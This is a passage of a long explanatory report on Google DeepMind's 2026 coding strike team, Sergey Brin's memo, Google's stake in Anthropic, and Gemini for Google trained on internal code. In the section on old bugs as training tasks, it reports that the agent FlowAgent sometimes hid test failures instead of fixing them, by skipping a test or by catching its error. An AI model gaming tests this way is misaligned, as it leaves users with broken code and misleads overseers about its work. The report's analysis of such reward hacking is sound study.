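The harness, the software around the model, probably mattered as much as any of this. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% in the Terminus 2 harness and 77.3% in OpenAI's Codex. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% in Terminus 2, but Codesota's *Terminus-KIRA / Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists a score of 74.8% in a second harness, and Codesota's *TongAgents / Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists 80.2% in a third. Gemini's largest gain, almost 12 points, is nearly four times its lead over Opus 4.6 in Google's table. So with a good enough harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro could do considerably more than its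 official score suggested.

A researcher who spends a day with Claude Code and a day with one of Google's tools is comparing complete products, but may well attribute the difference to the models. Bloomberg's sources also described rivals' coding *tools* as more effective and popular. Brin seems to have seen the problem similarly. Keegan's *Google DeepMind builds “strike team” to catch up to Anthropic models* quotes a memo, reported by The Information, in which Brin wrote of a gap in "agentic execution", which depends on both the model and the harness.

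The researchers' judgment was therefore reasonable even though Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 had the same scores. Anthropic's better harness could explain that judgment, as could, less certainly, an advantage on long or loosely specified tasks. Once Opus 4.7 came out, the researchers could also cite its SWE-bench Pro results.

### Google's stake in its rival

Google was also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers. It began investing in 2023, and before April 2026 it had put in more than $3 billion and held about 14% of the company, according to the Miami Herald's *Alphabet to invest $40 billion in thriving AI company*, which cites CNBC.

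Google greatly increased that commitment in the same month as the strike team reports. On April 24, Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google would invest $10 billion in cash immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. Amazon, Anthropic's other big backer, had announced a $5 billion investment that week, with an option to add up to $20 billion.

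Google also supplies Anthropic with AI chips called TPUs, which it designs with Broadcom. Anthropic uses them alongside chips from Amazon and Nvidia. On April 6, Google Cloud (2026) announced that Anthropic would get "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027. Companies measure large data centers by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear reactor. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* takes the 3.5-gigawatt figure from a Broadcom filing and reports that this capacity is in addition to one gigawatt due in 2026.

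The Next Web reported that the April 24 investment deal included five gigawatts of capacity over five years and access to up to one million TPUs. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) calls this capacity additional, but the Miami Herald does not separate the two agreements, so adding their figures together is risky.

More details came out when Anthropic prepared to go public that fall. Google could tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google also had an option to buy $10 billion of shares at the offering price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) says that any purchase under this option would reduce what Anthropic could draw from a separate financing arrangement with Google. That arrangement is probably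 the $30 billion promised in April, in which case the $10 billion would not add to the $40 billion total.

Google took up the option. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts Google's stake after the offering at 13.7% and Amazon's at 14.7%. Google's share had hardly changed since before April, even though it had invested billions more, because other investors had also put in large sums. Anthropic went public on November 19 at $83 a share. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the combined value of the two stakes at that price at more than $300 billion. Dividing that total in proportion to the stakes makes Google's worth about $145 billion.

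The shares give Google little control. They carry full economic rights but generally no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

The April investment does not by itself show that Google thought Gemini alone was not enough, although The Next Web called it an admission of that. Google first invested in Anthropic two years before Claude Code existed, and it would profit from a stake in a fast-growing customer however good Gemini was. Google also earns money from Claude by renting computers to Anthropic and selling access to the model through Vertex AI. Anthropic's filing lists at least $269 billion in computing commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

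These arrangements reduce Google's financial loss if programmers keep choosing Claude. But they don't give Gemini's developers the records of long coding jobs that Anthropic can learn from, and Google can't train or run Gemini on the TPUs Anthropic rents.

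## The strike team and Brin's memo, April 2026

The Information broke the story of the strike team on April 20, 2026, according to DigitalToday, a South Korean technology news site. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 four days earlier. The Information relied on a memo by Brin and on several unnamed people, who did not all vouch for every claim. Capital Brief, GMT8 Press' *Google forms dedicated team to enhance code for large models* (2026) and Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic Closes In* (2026) summarized the article and passed on how many people stood behind each point:

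| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| DeepMind formed a team to improve its coding models | Three people |
| Sebastian Borgeaud leads it | Three people |
| A recent Anthropic model partly prompted the move | Two people |
| Google has an internal leaderboard for use of Jetski, its engineers' coding tool | Two people |
| Brin and Kavukcuoglu are directly involved | One person |

The two people who mentioned an Anthropic model more likely meant Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced the week before Opus 4.7. They probably did not mean Opus 4.7, because four days is very little time to set up a team and for word of it to reach a reporter.

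The new model was more the trigger for the strike team than the underlying cause. A DeepMind engineer told Fortune that the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). By the time a company notices such a mistake, the engineer said, months have passed and it has to catch up. Two people told Reuters that a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left fewer resources for coding (Cai, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). Both articles date from August 2026, when it was widely known that Google had fallen behind, so hindsight may have shaped these explanations.

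### The team's task

The team's goal was to make Gemini better at long coding tasks. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* gives the example of writing software from scratch, which requires a model to read files and work out what the user wants. The usual benchmarks barely tested either ability, so the choice of task suggests that DeepMind's leaders trusted their researchers' experience with Claude more than Gemini's respectable scores on them.

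Training a model to write new software is also harder than training it to fix bugs, because a program that doesn't exist yet has no tests. Someone has to write them, and the tests have to pass the many reasonable designs that their writer didn't think of.

How well an agent works out what the user wants is even harder to score. Suppose an engineer asks for a tool to keep track of a team's experiments. On its tenth step, the agent assumes that each experiment has one owner and designs the database accordingly. It then spends 300 steps building searches and reports on that database, and every test it writes passes. If most of the team's experiments have several owners, the tool is close to useless, even though the code is clean and does what the agent intended. A better agent would have checked the team's existing records or asked the engineer before designing the database.

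### Who led it

Borgeaud, a research engineer at DeepMind, led the team. Three sources told The Information this, and a former Google employee told Bloomberg the same thing a day later, according to The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a full reprint of Bloomberg's report. The former employee may have been one of the original three sources, so the two reports may not be independent, but no outlet has cited a source who named a different day-to-day leader.

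Many headlines nevertheless named Brin as the team's leader. The full headline of Machine Heart's *Can Google Catch Up?* says he leads it. Wallstreetcn's article opens by saying that Brin personally assembled the team in secret, then names Borgeaud as its leader further down. The mistake is understandable, since The Information's story quotes Brin at length and hardly anyone outside the field had heard of Borgeaud.

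Borgeaud previously ran pretraining for Gemini, according to heise online. This background is slightly surprising for the job, because labs usually teach a model to finish long tasks in post-training. But someone who has run pretraining knows how to choose and prepare very large datasets of text and code, and The Information also reported that Google was putting more weight on models trained on its own internal code. His appointment may mean that Google expected to change Gemini's training data as well as its post-training.

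The reports contain much less about what Brin did in the team. "Directly involved" could mean anything from working on the model every day to sitting in on a weekly meeting. Later accounts make a more active role plausible. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on", and one of Cai's sources said that he informally influenced model training and used his standing as a co-founder to steer resources toward particular areas. But both were describing his work on Gemini in general, and neither mentioned the strike team.

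Kavukcuoglu had more formal authority. He had overseen Gemini's development since at least the summer of 2025, according to five of Cai's sources, so he already ran the model the team was working on. In 2025 Pichai had also made him Google's chief AI architect, to build Gemini into the company's products. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that in that role he was working with Google's main engineering team to merge its internal coding tools.

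Borgeaud is the only ordinary member the reports name, and they don't give the team's size. Bloomberg also reported that John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, was working on AI coding, but did not say he was on the team. Early that summer, The Information reported that Google was giving the team, "originally a short-term group", a formal structure and a wider task.

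### What Brin wrote

Brin's memo went to DeepMind's staff shortly before the story appeared. In its most quoted sentence, he wrote that to win the "final sprint", Google had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and turn its models into "primary developers". Keegan and TechRadar's *‘We must urgently bridge the gap’* give the same wording. Other versions are less reliable. DigitalToday, for instance, quotes Brin as calling agents the final battleground of the AI competition, which is probably "final sprint" translated into Korean and back into English.

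According to TechRadar, The Information's story described Brin's end goal for the coding effort as "AI takeoff", meaning AI that can improve itself. Brin had already linked coding to self-improvement in his February 2025 memo.

"Agentic execution" means carrying a task through many steps to the end, so Brin was complaining about Gemini's ability to finish jobs, not its ability to write a good piece of code on request. His sentence, written to employees rather than the public, was also the clearest admission that spring by anyone at the top of Google that the company was behind.

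A "primary developer" does most of the work on a program, while people set the goals and check the results. Press coverage linked Brin's call for AI to take that role to two figures. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, had said in February that coding agents wrote about half of the company's code, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's. Wallstreetcn calls the difference the direct trigger for Google's move, a stronger claim than The Information's sources made. Companies count AI-written code differently, and the share doesn't measure whether AI is the primary developer. An engineer who dictates each function to a model may still be the primary developer, even if AI writes 90% of the code.

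In Wallstreetcn's version of the sentence, Brin also calls on staff to change course. The English text appears to be a translation from Chinese, so his exact word is uncertain, though it may have been "pivot".

Brin wrote in the memo that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents" for complex tasks with many steps, as quoted in The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic*. The Decoder reported this as a requirement, while heise online wrote that Brin had urged employees to do it. The original wording falls between the two, since Brin held no executive post and "must be forced" reads like a demand that managers impose a rule. He was referring only to the engineers who build Gemini, not to all of Google's engineers.

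Brin had already asked the same staff to code with Google's own AI in February 2025. He was now writing about forcing them to, which suggests that too few had done so. Google barred most employees from using Claude Code and Codex because of security concerns, but Bloomberg's report gives one reason why Google's own tools went unused. Three former employees said that some DeepMind teams, including people working on Gemini, used Claude Code. Those engineers sensibly chose the better tool, but Google didn't learn whether Gemini could have done the same tasks. Requiring internal agents would make the people best able to fix Gemini its most demanding users, though it might also slow them down for a while.

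### The town hall

In April, Brin also spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall and urged DeepMind to move faster, one person told Cai. Cai linked the speech to Anthropic's progress with Mythos Preview. Reuters first reported the meeting in August and gave no exact date, so it is unclear whether the speech came before or after the memo. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's recent involvement and did not make him available for an interview.

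Two people familiar with his remarks also said that over several months he had pressed important AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. This was a bigger request at DeepMind than it would have been at Anthropic or OpenAI, because DeepMind had always pursued a wider range of research, and some of its teams were free to work on projects unrelated to Gemini.

### Divided efforts on coding

A Bloomberg report published on April 21 covers some of the same ground but focuses on how Google had organized its work on coding. One person said the crowded range of products came from five units (DeepMind, Google Cloud, Google Core, Google Labs and Android), each promoting AI coding in a different way. Kathy Korevec, who had run the coding agent Jules and had just left for OpenAI, also wrote publicly of "smart teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways" and called it a systems problem, not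 a talent problem.

Korevec had just joined a competitor, and her complaint was about the tools Google offered to developers, while the strike team worked on the model. But if she was right, a new team of talented people was at most part of the remedy, because a better model would not have fixed the duplicated harnesses.

A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that Kavukcuoglu and the main engineering team would bring the company's internal coding tools together under Antigravity in the coming weeks. This was the most concrete thing Google confirmed that month. The plan covered the tools that Google's own engineers used, so it would not have helped customers choosing between Antigravity, Jules and Gemini CLI. But a shared internal harness could be quite useful to the strike team, because it would gather the agents' failures in one place.

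The report also describes a disagreement that a reorganization couldn't easily settle. Former employees said that AI researchers wanted to move as fast as possible, while more traditional senior engineers held code to exacting standards. Strict review could limit the benefit of Brin's idea of models as primary developers. If an agent writes a change in ten minutes and a careful reviewer needs two hours to approve it, a faster agent only makes the review queue longer. Google could relax its standards, which is risky for software that billions of people use, or train Gemini to write code that strict reviewers accept the first time.

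### Google's reply

Google responded to the stories in The Information and Bloomberg with nearly the same statement. A spokesperson told The Information that the company was seeing "tremendous adoption" of its internal coding tools, that the tools were "turbocharging" its model development, and that "we're really focused here", as quoted in Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026). The statement to Bloomberg named Antigravity as one of the tools.

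In the statement, Google neither confirmed nor denied that the team existed. It also avoided saying whether Claude was better than Gemini. Wide use of a tool among employees doesn't show that it is better, because their employer can forbid the alternatives. Google was more direct in August, when a spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and agentic work.

### The supposed deadline

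Some secondary coverage said the team had to deliver by Google I/O, the company's developer conference in May. This seems to be a guess. Bloomberg reported no such deadline, and neither did Capital Brief, Android Authority or heise online, which all covered The Information's story in some detail. A temporary group may well have had an end date, and Google often presents new models at I/O. However, a month would have been very little time for the job. A lab can revise a model's post-training in a month, but it could hardly collect a new set of long coding tasks, train on them and test the result.

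### Early reactions

About a week before The Information's report, the programmer Steve Yegge, a former Google employee, called Google a mediocre engineering organization that didn't know how far behind it was. He blamed an industry-wide hiring freeze, saying that nobody was arriving from outside to tell Google's engineers. A Google employee replied "on behalf of" the company that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used coding agents every week (thread collected in Willison, 2026). Yegge repeated his criticism on April 20, the day the report appeared.

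The figure of 40,000 is evidence against the charge that Google's engineers had ignored agents. It shows little about how well the agents worked, because an engineer who tries one once and gives up counts the same as one who uses it all week. Bloomberg's sources said that some engineers were struggling to adopt AI coding at all, and in a company of Google's size that could be true even if the figure is correct.

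Deepti Srivastava, a former Google executive who now runs an AI startup, told Bloomberg that the market was moving too fast for large companies to think before acting. Keith Zhai, a co-founder of another startup, said that programmers were switching between Claude Code and Codex and often didn't consider Google. TechRadar warned readers that they might never see the team's work, because Google could not release a model trained on its private code.

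Google's advantages were plenty of money and computing power, strong underlying models, and a founder who had done this before. Machine Heart compared Brin's new push with his earlier return, which it said had lifted Gemini to the front of the industry. This gives him somewhat too much credit, since hundreds of people built Gemini, but he had shown that he would stay involved for years.

A rough calculation suggests that money wasn't the obstacle for Google, despite an argument that the cost of running agents would hold it back more than any lack of technique. In Vals AI's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.52 per Terminal-Bench task. If 40,000 engineers each gave an agent 20 such tasks every working day, the total would be about $100 million a year at public prices. If each task cost ten times as much, it would be about $1 billion, a tenth of the cash that Google agreed to put into Anthropic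 that week.

Chips were the tighter limit. A former employee told Bloomberg that engineers who tried to use the internal coding tools often ran into capacity limits because other work needed the same computers. This would have frustrated Brin's plan, since Google could not force people to use agents it lacked the capacity to run. The Decoder noted that OpenAI faced a similar shortage and had shut down its video generator, Sora, to free up computing power.

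The shortage would also have slowed the research. Each attempt at reinforcement learning on a job that lasts several hours ties up chips for that long, so a team with fewer chips can try fewer tasks and test fewer training ideas. The strike team's technique therefore depended on how much computing power Google's leaders gave the team, and Brin and Kavukcuoglu were in a better position than Borgeaud to get more.

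## Training Gemini on Google's internal code

Sources for The Information's story on the strike team also said that Google was relying more heavily on models trained on its private code, according to The Decoder's summary. Google couldn't release these models, but they could speed up its internal work and help it build better public models. Until then, according to heise online, Google had designed its models mainly for outside customers.

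Google's reply to the story didn't mention these models, but its engineers have since described one in detail. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra et al., 2026) presents Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini trained on roughly a trillion tokens of internal data. Google tested it with 29,000 of its developers in September 2025, seven months before the story appeared. Google was therefore training models on its private code before the strike team existed, and only the greater reliance on this training can have been new.

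### Why public code is poor preparation for Google

Google develops most of its software in a single repository, google3, which holds billions of lines of code. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene et al., 2026) describes how engineers change that code. An engineer edits the code in Cider, an in-house editor, and sends the edits as a "changelist" to Critique, the in-house review system. A testing system called TAP then runs every test in the repository that depends on the edited code, and a colleague reviews the change before it is added to the repository.

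A model trained on public code has seen little or nothing of these tools or the rules that go with them. For example, most Java programmers get the current time with `Instant.now()`. In *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) report that they had to tell their model to write `Timesource.system().now()` instead. Public code would hardly ever teach a model to prefer that form, because it has so many examples of `Instant.now()`.

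Google's bugs also differ from those in public tests. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 Google bugs with the bugs in SWE-bench. Only 18% of Google's bug reports contained at least two words that looked like names from the code, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench, so an agent has fewer terms to search for. Almost every SWE-bench fix was under 100 lines long, but only about 40% of Google's were.

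The researchers then gave Passerine, an agent running on an ordinary Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20 tries at each of 178 Google bugs. It found at least one correct fix for 43% of the bugs reported by automatic tools, but for only 17.9% of those reported by people. The automatic reports usually explain how to reproduce the bug. Some of the difficulty therefore came from bug reports that lacked detail, which training on Google's code would only partly make up for.

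Written instructions can supply some of the missing knowledge. In *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*, Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro translate six YouTube models from TensorFlow to JAX, two frameworks for building AI models. A single agent with general instructions satisfied about 40% of a checklist of what the new code should contain. A group of agents with a planner and detailed house rules, some of them drawn from two finished translations, satisfied about 78%. But the same rules, about 3,000 lines long, did not help a single agent working without a planner. The best argument for training on internal code is that knowledge a model learns in training takes up no space in its input.

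### From finished code to the work behind it

Google was training models on its internal code by 2023. That May, *Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023) introduced DIDACT, a method of training on the process of writing software as well as the finished files. Google could do this because its tools had logged engineers' work for decades. Each training example consists of a state (the code as it stands), an intent (a reason to change it, such as an error message) and an action (what the engineer did in response).

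Failed builds make good training examples. Google keeps a snapshot every time an engineer saves a file and a log every time a build runs, according to Google Research's *Safely repairing broken builds with ML*. If a build fails at an engineer's second snapshot and succeeds at the fifth, the second snapshot and the error message become the question, and the difference between the two snapshots becomes the answer. Kini and colleagues report that this produced millions of examples without hand labeling. Review comments work similarly, with the comment as the question and the engineer's next edit as the answer. Google's reviewers write millions of comments a year, according to Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML*.

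*Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose' to help employees write* (Langley, Business Insider, February 2024) reported that Google had given its employees a model called Goose. Internal documents described it as a "descendant of Gemini" trained on 25 years of the company's engineering expertise. Tech Newsday's *Google’s internal AI model drives programming productivity* gives its input limit as 28,000 tokens, which is too little for most agent work. Requests from the agent Passerine to its model averaged between 136,000 and 226,000 characters, or very roughly 34,000 to 56,000 tokens. Goose was probably better suited to answering questions and writing short pieces of code.

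The early internal models succeeded most clearly in migrations, where engineers make the same kind of change throughout a large codebase. Nikolov and colleagues used a Gemini model tuned with the DIDACT method to widen ID numbers in Google's advertising code from 32 to 64 bits. AI wrote 80% of the merged code changes, and the engineers estimated that the work took half as long as it would have by hand. In another project, the model updated 5,359 old test files in three months, and Google merged about 87% of the AI-written code unchanged. The reviewers couldn't go any faster, so the team limited how many changes it sent them.

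*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports similar time savings across 39 migrations, for which a model generated 74% of the code changes. The engineers involved estimated these savings without comparing against a control group. The jobs were also repetitive and came with precise instructions, and other software did much of the searching for places to edit. A model that is very good at making thousands of small edits like these can still fail at one long task.

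### How Google trained Gemini for Google

Gemini for Google used the same kinds of records on a much larger scale. Kini and colleagues give this sample mixture, though only as an illustration:

| Data | Share | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Finished code | 25% | A missing stretch of a file, given the code before and after it |
| Activity timelines | 23% | The next step in a developer's sequence of searches, edits and tool use |
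| Issues and fixes | 22% | The edit that repaired a failed build, a failed test or a bug |
| Code changes | 20% | The edit that carries out a description or answers a reviewer's comment |
| Knowledge | 5% | Design documents, manuals and answers from an internal question site |
| Logs and performance | 5% | Records of running systems, and edits that made them faster |

When the model learns from an edit, training counts only its errors on the changed code. Otherwise it would mostly learn to copy the unchanged parts of the file.

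In its first attempt, the team took a fully pretrained Gemini and continued training it on internal data. The model did well on Google's existing code, but its score fell from 16.6% to 1.3% on competitive programming and from 45.8% to 11.9% on data science problems. The team then branched off from an earlier point in pretraining and mixed some of Gemini's original data back in. This version scored 12.0% on competitive programming and 39.0% on data science.

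Gemini's mixture-of-experts design caused another problem. In this design, a router sends each token to a few of many specialized parts of the network, called experts. Internal data is so uniform that the router overloaded a few experts and dropped tokens. Progress stalled about 45% of the way through the run, and the team had to change the routing. In post-training, the team added records of employees accepting, rejecting or rewriting AI suggestions.

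For the September 2025 trial, Google randomly assigned developers either Gemini for Google or the ordinary Gemini, without telling them which. The developers used the models mostly for agent work in their editors. Over seven working days, Gemini for Google needed 23% fewer iterations per turn, and the share of its accepted code that survived into the final change was 17% higher. The ordinary model took more turns to get Google's build rules and imports right. Some of its users thought the tool had gotten worse and looked for ways to leave the experiment.

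The trial is strong evidence that internal training helps inside Google, because it was large, randomized and blind. But both models were versions of Gemini 2.5, so it didn't measure how the internal model would have compared with Claude.

The benefit outside Google's code was small. On SWE-bench Verified, the internal model scored 5% higher than the ordinary one. If the ordinary model scored close to the 59.6% that Google had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gain was about three points, which could be due to chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, the internal model scored 16% lower.

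### Old bugs as tasks for reinforcement learning

The training described so far teaches a model to imitate engineers. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks that a computer can score. Google's archive of fixed bugs contains many such tasks because engineers often wrote tests along with their fixes.

Rondon and colleagues built software that turns such a bug back into a task, much as SWE-bench does with public bugs. While the agent works, the software hides the real fix and every later change to the repository, including in code search.

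The researchers used this to evaluate agents, but nearly the same software could work for reinforcement learning. Google probably uses it that way, but this is an inference, since Kini and colleagues' paper doesn't cover training on agents' own attempts.

Old bugs need careful filtering before they make good tasks. Rondon and colleagues removed bugs with unreliable tests and bugs whose tests require a name or value that nobody could work out from the report. Wrong fixes could still pass the remaining tests. In 50 of the bugs, the tests failed only when they ran in a certain order. Passerine got the tests to pass for 34 of these bugs but found a correct fix for only 12. Reinforcement learning would have rewarded only wrong fixes for the other 22.

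In October 2025, Google started running an agent called FlowAgent throughout the company. When a code change fails its tests, FlowAgent tries to fix it before the engineer does, using a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro tuned on internal code. In an earlier check of 195 failures, three experienced developers judged 67% of its fixes correct. In everyday use, FlowAgent has posted fixes on 295,508 changes. Developers looked at 65,069 of these and applied 28,554, about one in ten of the total posted.

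That low share understates FlowAgent's performance, because some fixes arrived after the engineer had started on the problem, and some engineers read the fix and typed it in themselves. But Ziftci and colleagues also found that FlowAgent sometimes hid a test failure instead of fixing it. One of its fixes marked the failing test to be skipped, and another caught the test's error message so that the test could no longer fail. Both would receive full reward in reinforcement learning unless the trainer also checked for such tricks.

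A company that runs out of old bugs to train a model on can create new ones. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a method in which a model plants a bug in a working codebase and an agent tries to repair it, with tests to check the result. Google3 would suit this method because it is large and well tested, though there is no public evidence that Google uses the method.

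### Why the internal models stay inside

Kini and colleagues confirm that the data behind Gemini for Google is confidential. The Information's sources say Google cannot release the models themselves, and heise online gives trade secrets as the reason.

Research on memorization supports this caution. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) tested StarCoder2, an open model whose training data is public. The researchers gave the model the first part of 1,000 Java passages that each appeared more than three times in that data, and checked whether it could produce the next 50 tokens. The largest version did so for 54.9% of the passages. After further training on 20,000 other Java files, it did so for only 23.5%, but it had also memorized some of the new files. Models reproduce repeated passages the most, so the rate for ordinary code would be lower.

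An outsider wouldn't have the beginnings of Google's files to use as prompts, which makes this attack harder. But Gemini for Google also learned from design documents and internal answers so that it could explain Google's systems to employees, and anyone with access to the model could ask it for the same explanations.

Passwords and access keys are another danger. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns to predict an access key the same way it learns any other text, and that keys can get into training data through private as well as public code. Developers can remove text that looks like a key, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in its recipe for Nvidia's models. But such a filter couldn't remove knowledge of how Google ranks search results, because that knowledge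 is spread over many files and documents. A model trained on records of Google's bugs might also help an attacker guess where similar, unfixed ones are.

Google would gain little by taking these risks. Customers don't work in google3, and for most other purposes Gemini for Google is about as good as the ordinary Gemini or somewhat worse.

### How a private model could improve a public one

The Decoder and Capital Brief both report that the internal models could help Google build better public ones, but neither explains how. There are several possible routes, and Google has confirmed only the first:

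| Route | What the public model would gain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Faster engineers | More experiments and better training software | Google says its internal coding tools speed up model development |
| Lessons about training | Better choices of data and timing | Google published some lessons; their use in public models is an inference |
| Better training tasks | Practice on realistic bugs with tests | Google built such tasks for evaluation; their use in training is an inference |
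| Filtered synthetic data | Records of successful attempts by the internal model | Inference |
| Teaching a second model | The internal model's way of answering | Inference |

The first route is also the safest, because no private code reaches the public model. Nikolov and colleagues reported in 2026 that their agents cut the time to translate one AI model from about 16 hours to 2, and another from about 32 hours to 5. Those were only two cases, both at YouTube, and neither model was part of Gemini. Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because researchers still have to wait for chips and training runs.

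Training tasks built from Google's old bugs could help more directly, but they would expose a publicly released Gemini to private code. The risk may be smaller than with ordinary training. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research in which code models memorized much less from reinforcement learning with human feedback than from pretraining. Google could avoid the problem by using the same method to build tasks from open-source projects.

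Synthetic data can also be made safe. The internal model could attempt each bug in an open-source project several times, software could discard the attempts that fail the tests, and the public model could learn from the rest. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes such sampling and filtering as common practice. But Google would gain little by using the internal model as the teacher, because its special knowledge is of little use on open-source code and it was at best slightly better than the ordinary Gemini. The same applies to distillation, in which a second model learns to imitate the first model's answers. If the questions were about Google's own systems, the answers would be more distinctive but could leak secrets into the public model.

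### Why so much code didn't put Google ahead

Google had billions of lines of code and decades of logs, yet its own researchers thought Claude was better at coding. This was partly because Google was short of chips and management attention, but the data was also less useful for training agents than its quantity suggests. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) attributes this to a "distribution mismatch" between ordinary training data and what agents experience when they work.

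Singhal and colleagues tested how much this matters. They midtrained a fairly small Nvidia model on 100 billion tokens, once with records of agents at work and once without. The rest of the data included repositories, proposed changes with their reviews, edit histories and build logs. Google has much the same kinds of data. All three versions below then had the same fine-tuning.

| Midtraining data | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
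|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without agent records | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With agent records | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Midtraining raised the SWE-bench Verified score by less than a point without agent records, and by 3.8 points when they made up only roughly a tenth of the data. The Terminal-Bench scores are noisy, and Google's logs may be richer than the public data that Nvidia used. Even so, the experiment is close to Google's situation, and it suggests that a company could add a lot more code without making its agents much better.

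Google's logs include long records of work done by people. A log shows that an engineer searched for a function, opened two files and edited a third, but it doesn't include the reasoning that connected these steps. An agent, by contrast, has to write out its reasoning and request each tool in an exact format.

Google tried to fill that gap by generating searches and reasoning that could have led to the final edit in old changelists. Kini and colleagues found that this data made the model worse at calling tools after post-training. They attribute this to the wordy style of the examples interfering with the precise syntax that tools require.

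FlowAgent has since produced real records of its work on 781,874 changes. For each change, Google can see whether the tests passed and often whether an engineer wanted the fix. But FlowAgent averages only about 21 tool calls per run, and Google stops each run after 30 minutes. The records can help train a model to repair failed tests, but they contain little about building a program from scratch over hundreds of steps, which was the strike team's goal.

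For that, Google needed records of people giving its agents long, difficult jobs. Anthropic could get such records from Claude Code's customers. Google already used logs of its engineers' work with AI tools in post-training Gemini for Google, so if the Gemini team used internal agents, as Brin demanded, their work could supply some of the records.

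## Required use of AI tools by Google's engineers

Brin's demand that engineers must use agents applied only to those who build Gemini. Managers elsewhere at Google used other means to push people toward AI tools, and the pressure varied by team.

### The rules and whom they covered

Much of the pressure on engineers was to use Jetski, Google's internal coding tool. Google tracks how much its teams use Jetski and ranks them, according to The Decoder, which compares the practice to Meta's tracking of tokens. Android Authority describes the tracking as a way to identify which employees have adopted the tool most aggressively. Neither outlet explains what counts as use, so the ranking could reward teams for getting more people to open Jetski each week or for using as many tokens as possible.

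It is also unclear how Jetski relates to Antigravity. Google's engineers have internal versions of Antigravity and Gemini CLI, and Jetski may be one of them. Jetski can do more than complete lines of code. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* (2026) describes a screenshot in which Jetski explains that a second agent had supplied the numbers for a report.

Google changed its position on counting AI use in performance reviews within about a year. In 2025, a spokesperson told Business Insider that the company was not considering it, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*, though Megan Kacholia, an engineering vice president, had already urged software engineers to use AI. By April 2026, a former employee had told Bloomberg that AI use did count, according to an article reprinted in The Star. Particle.news' *Google’s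 AI Tool Divide Exposes Tensions as Leaders Reject Lag Claim* summarizes a narrower account from Business Insider, which said that some engineering staff had specific AI goals tied to their reviews, such as using AI to write code.

Four employees told Business Insider that managers also expected some non-technical staff to use AI every day, and that some of these employees had heard their AI use would affect their reviews later in the year, according to People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*. Particle.news' *Big Tech Starts Scoring Staff on AI Use* adds that managers could decide how much weight to give AI use in reviews, and that some sales teams had weekly quotas for tools that record calls and take notes.

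| Measure | Whom it covered | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal agents for complex tasks | Engineers who build Gemini | Brin, in his memo |
| Rankings by Jetski use | Engineering teams; how many is unclear | Two people |
| Compulsory AI training sessions | Some teams outside DeepMind | Anonymous sources |
| AI use in engineers' reviews | At least some engineers | A former employee and others |
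| AI use in other employees' reviews | Some non-technical staff | Four employees |
| Weekly quotas for AI tools | Some sales teams | Employees |
| Ban on Claude Code and Codex | Most employees, with exceptions | People familiar with the matter |

The ban was the closest thing to a company-wide rule, and it restricted AI use rather than requiring it. The former employee Bloomberg cited did not limit the remark about reviews to one part of Google, so that practice may have been widespread among engineers, but one person's account is weak evidence of a policy covering tens of thousands of people. Other practices varied by team. Brian Saluzzo, one of the executives who oversaw the promotion of AI coding inside Google, had left shortly before Bloomberg's report.

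### The April dispute

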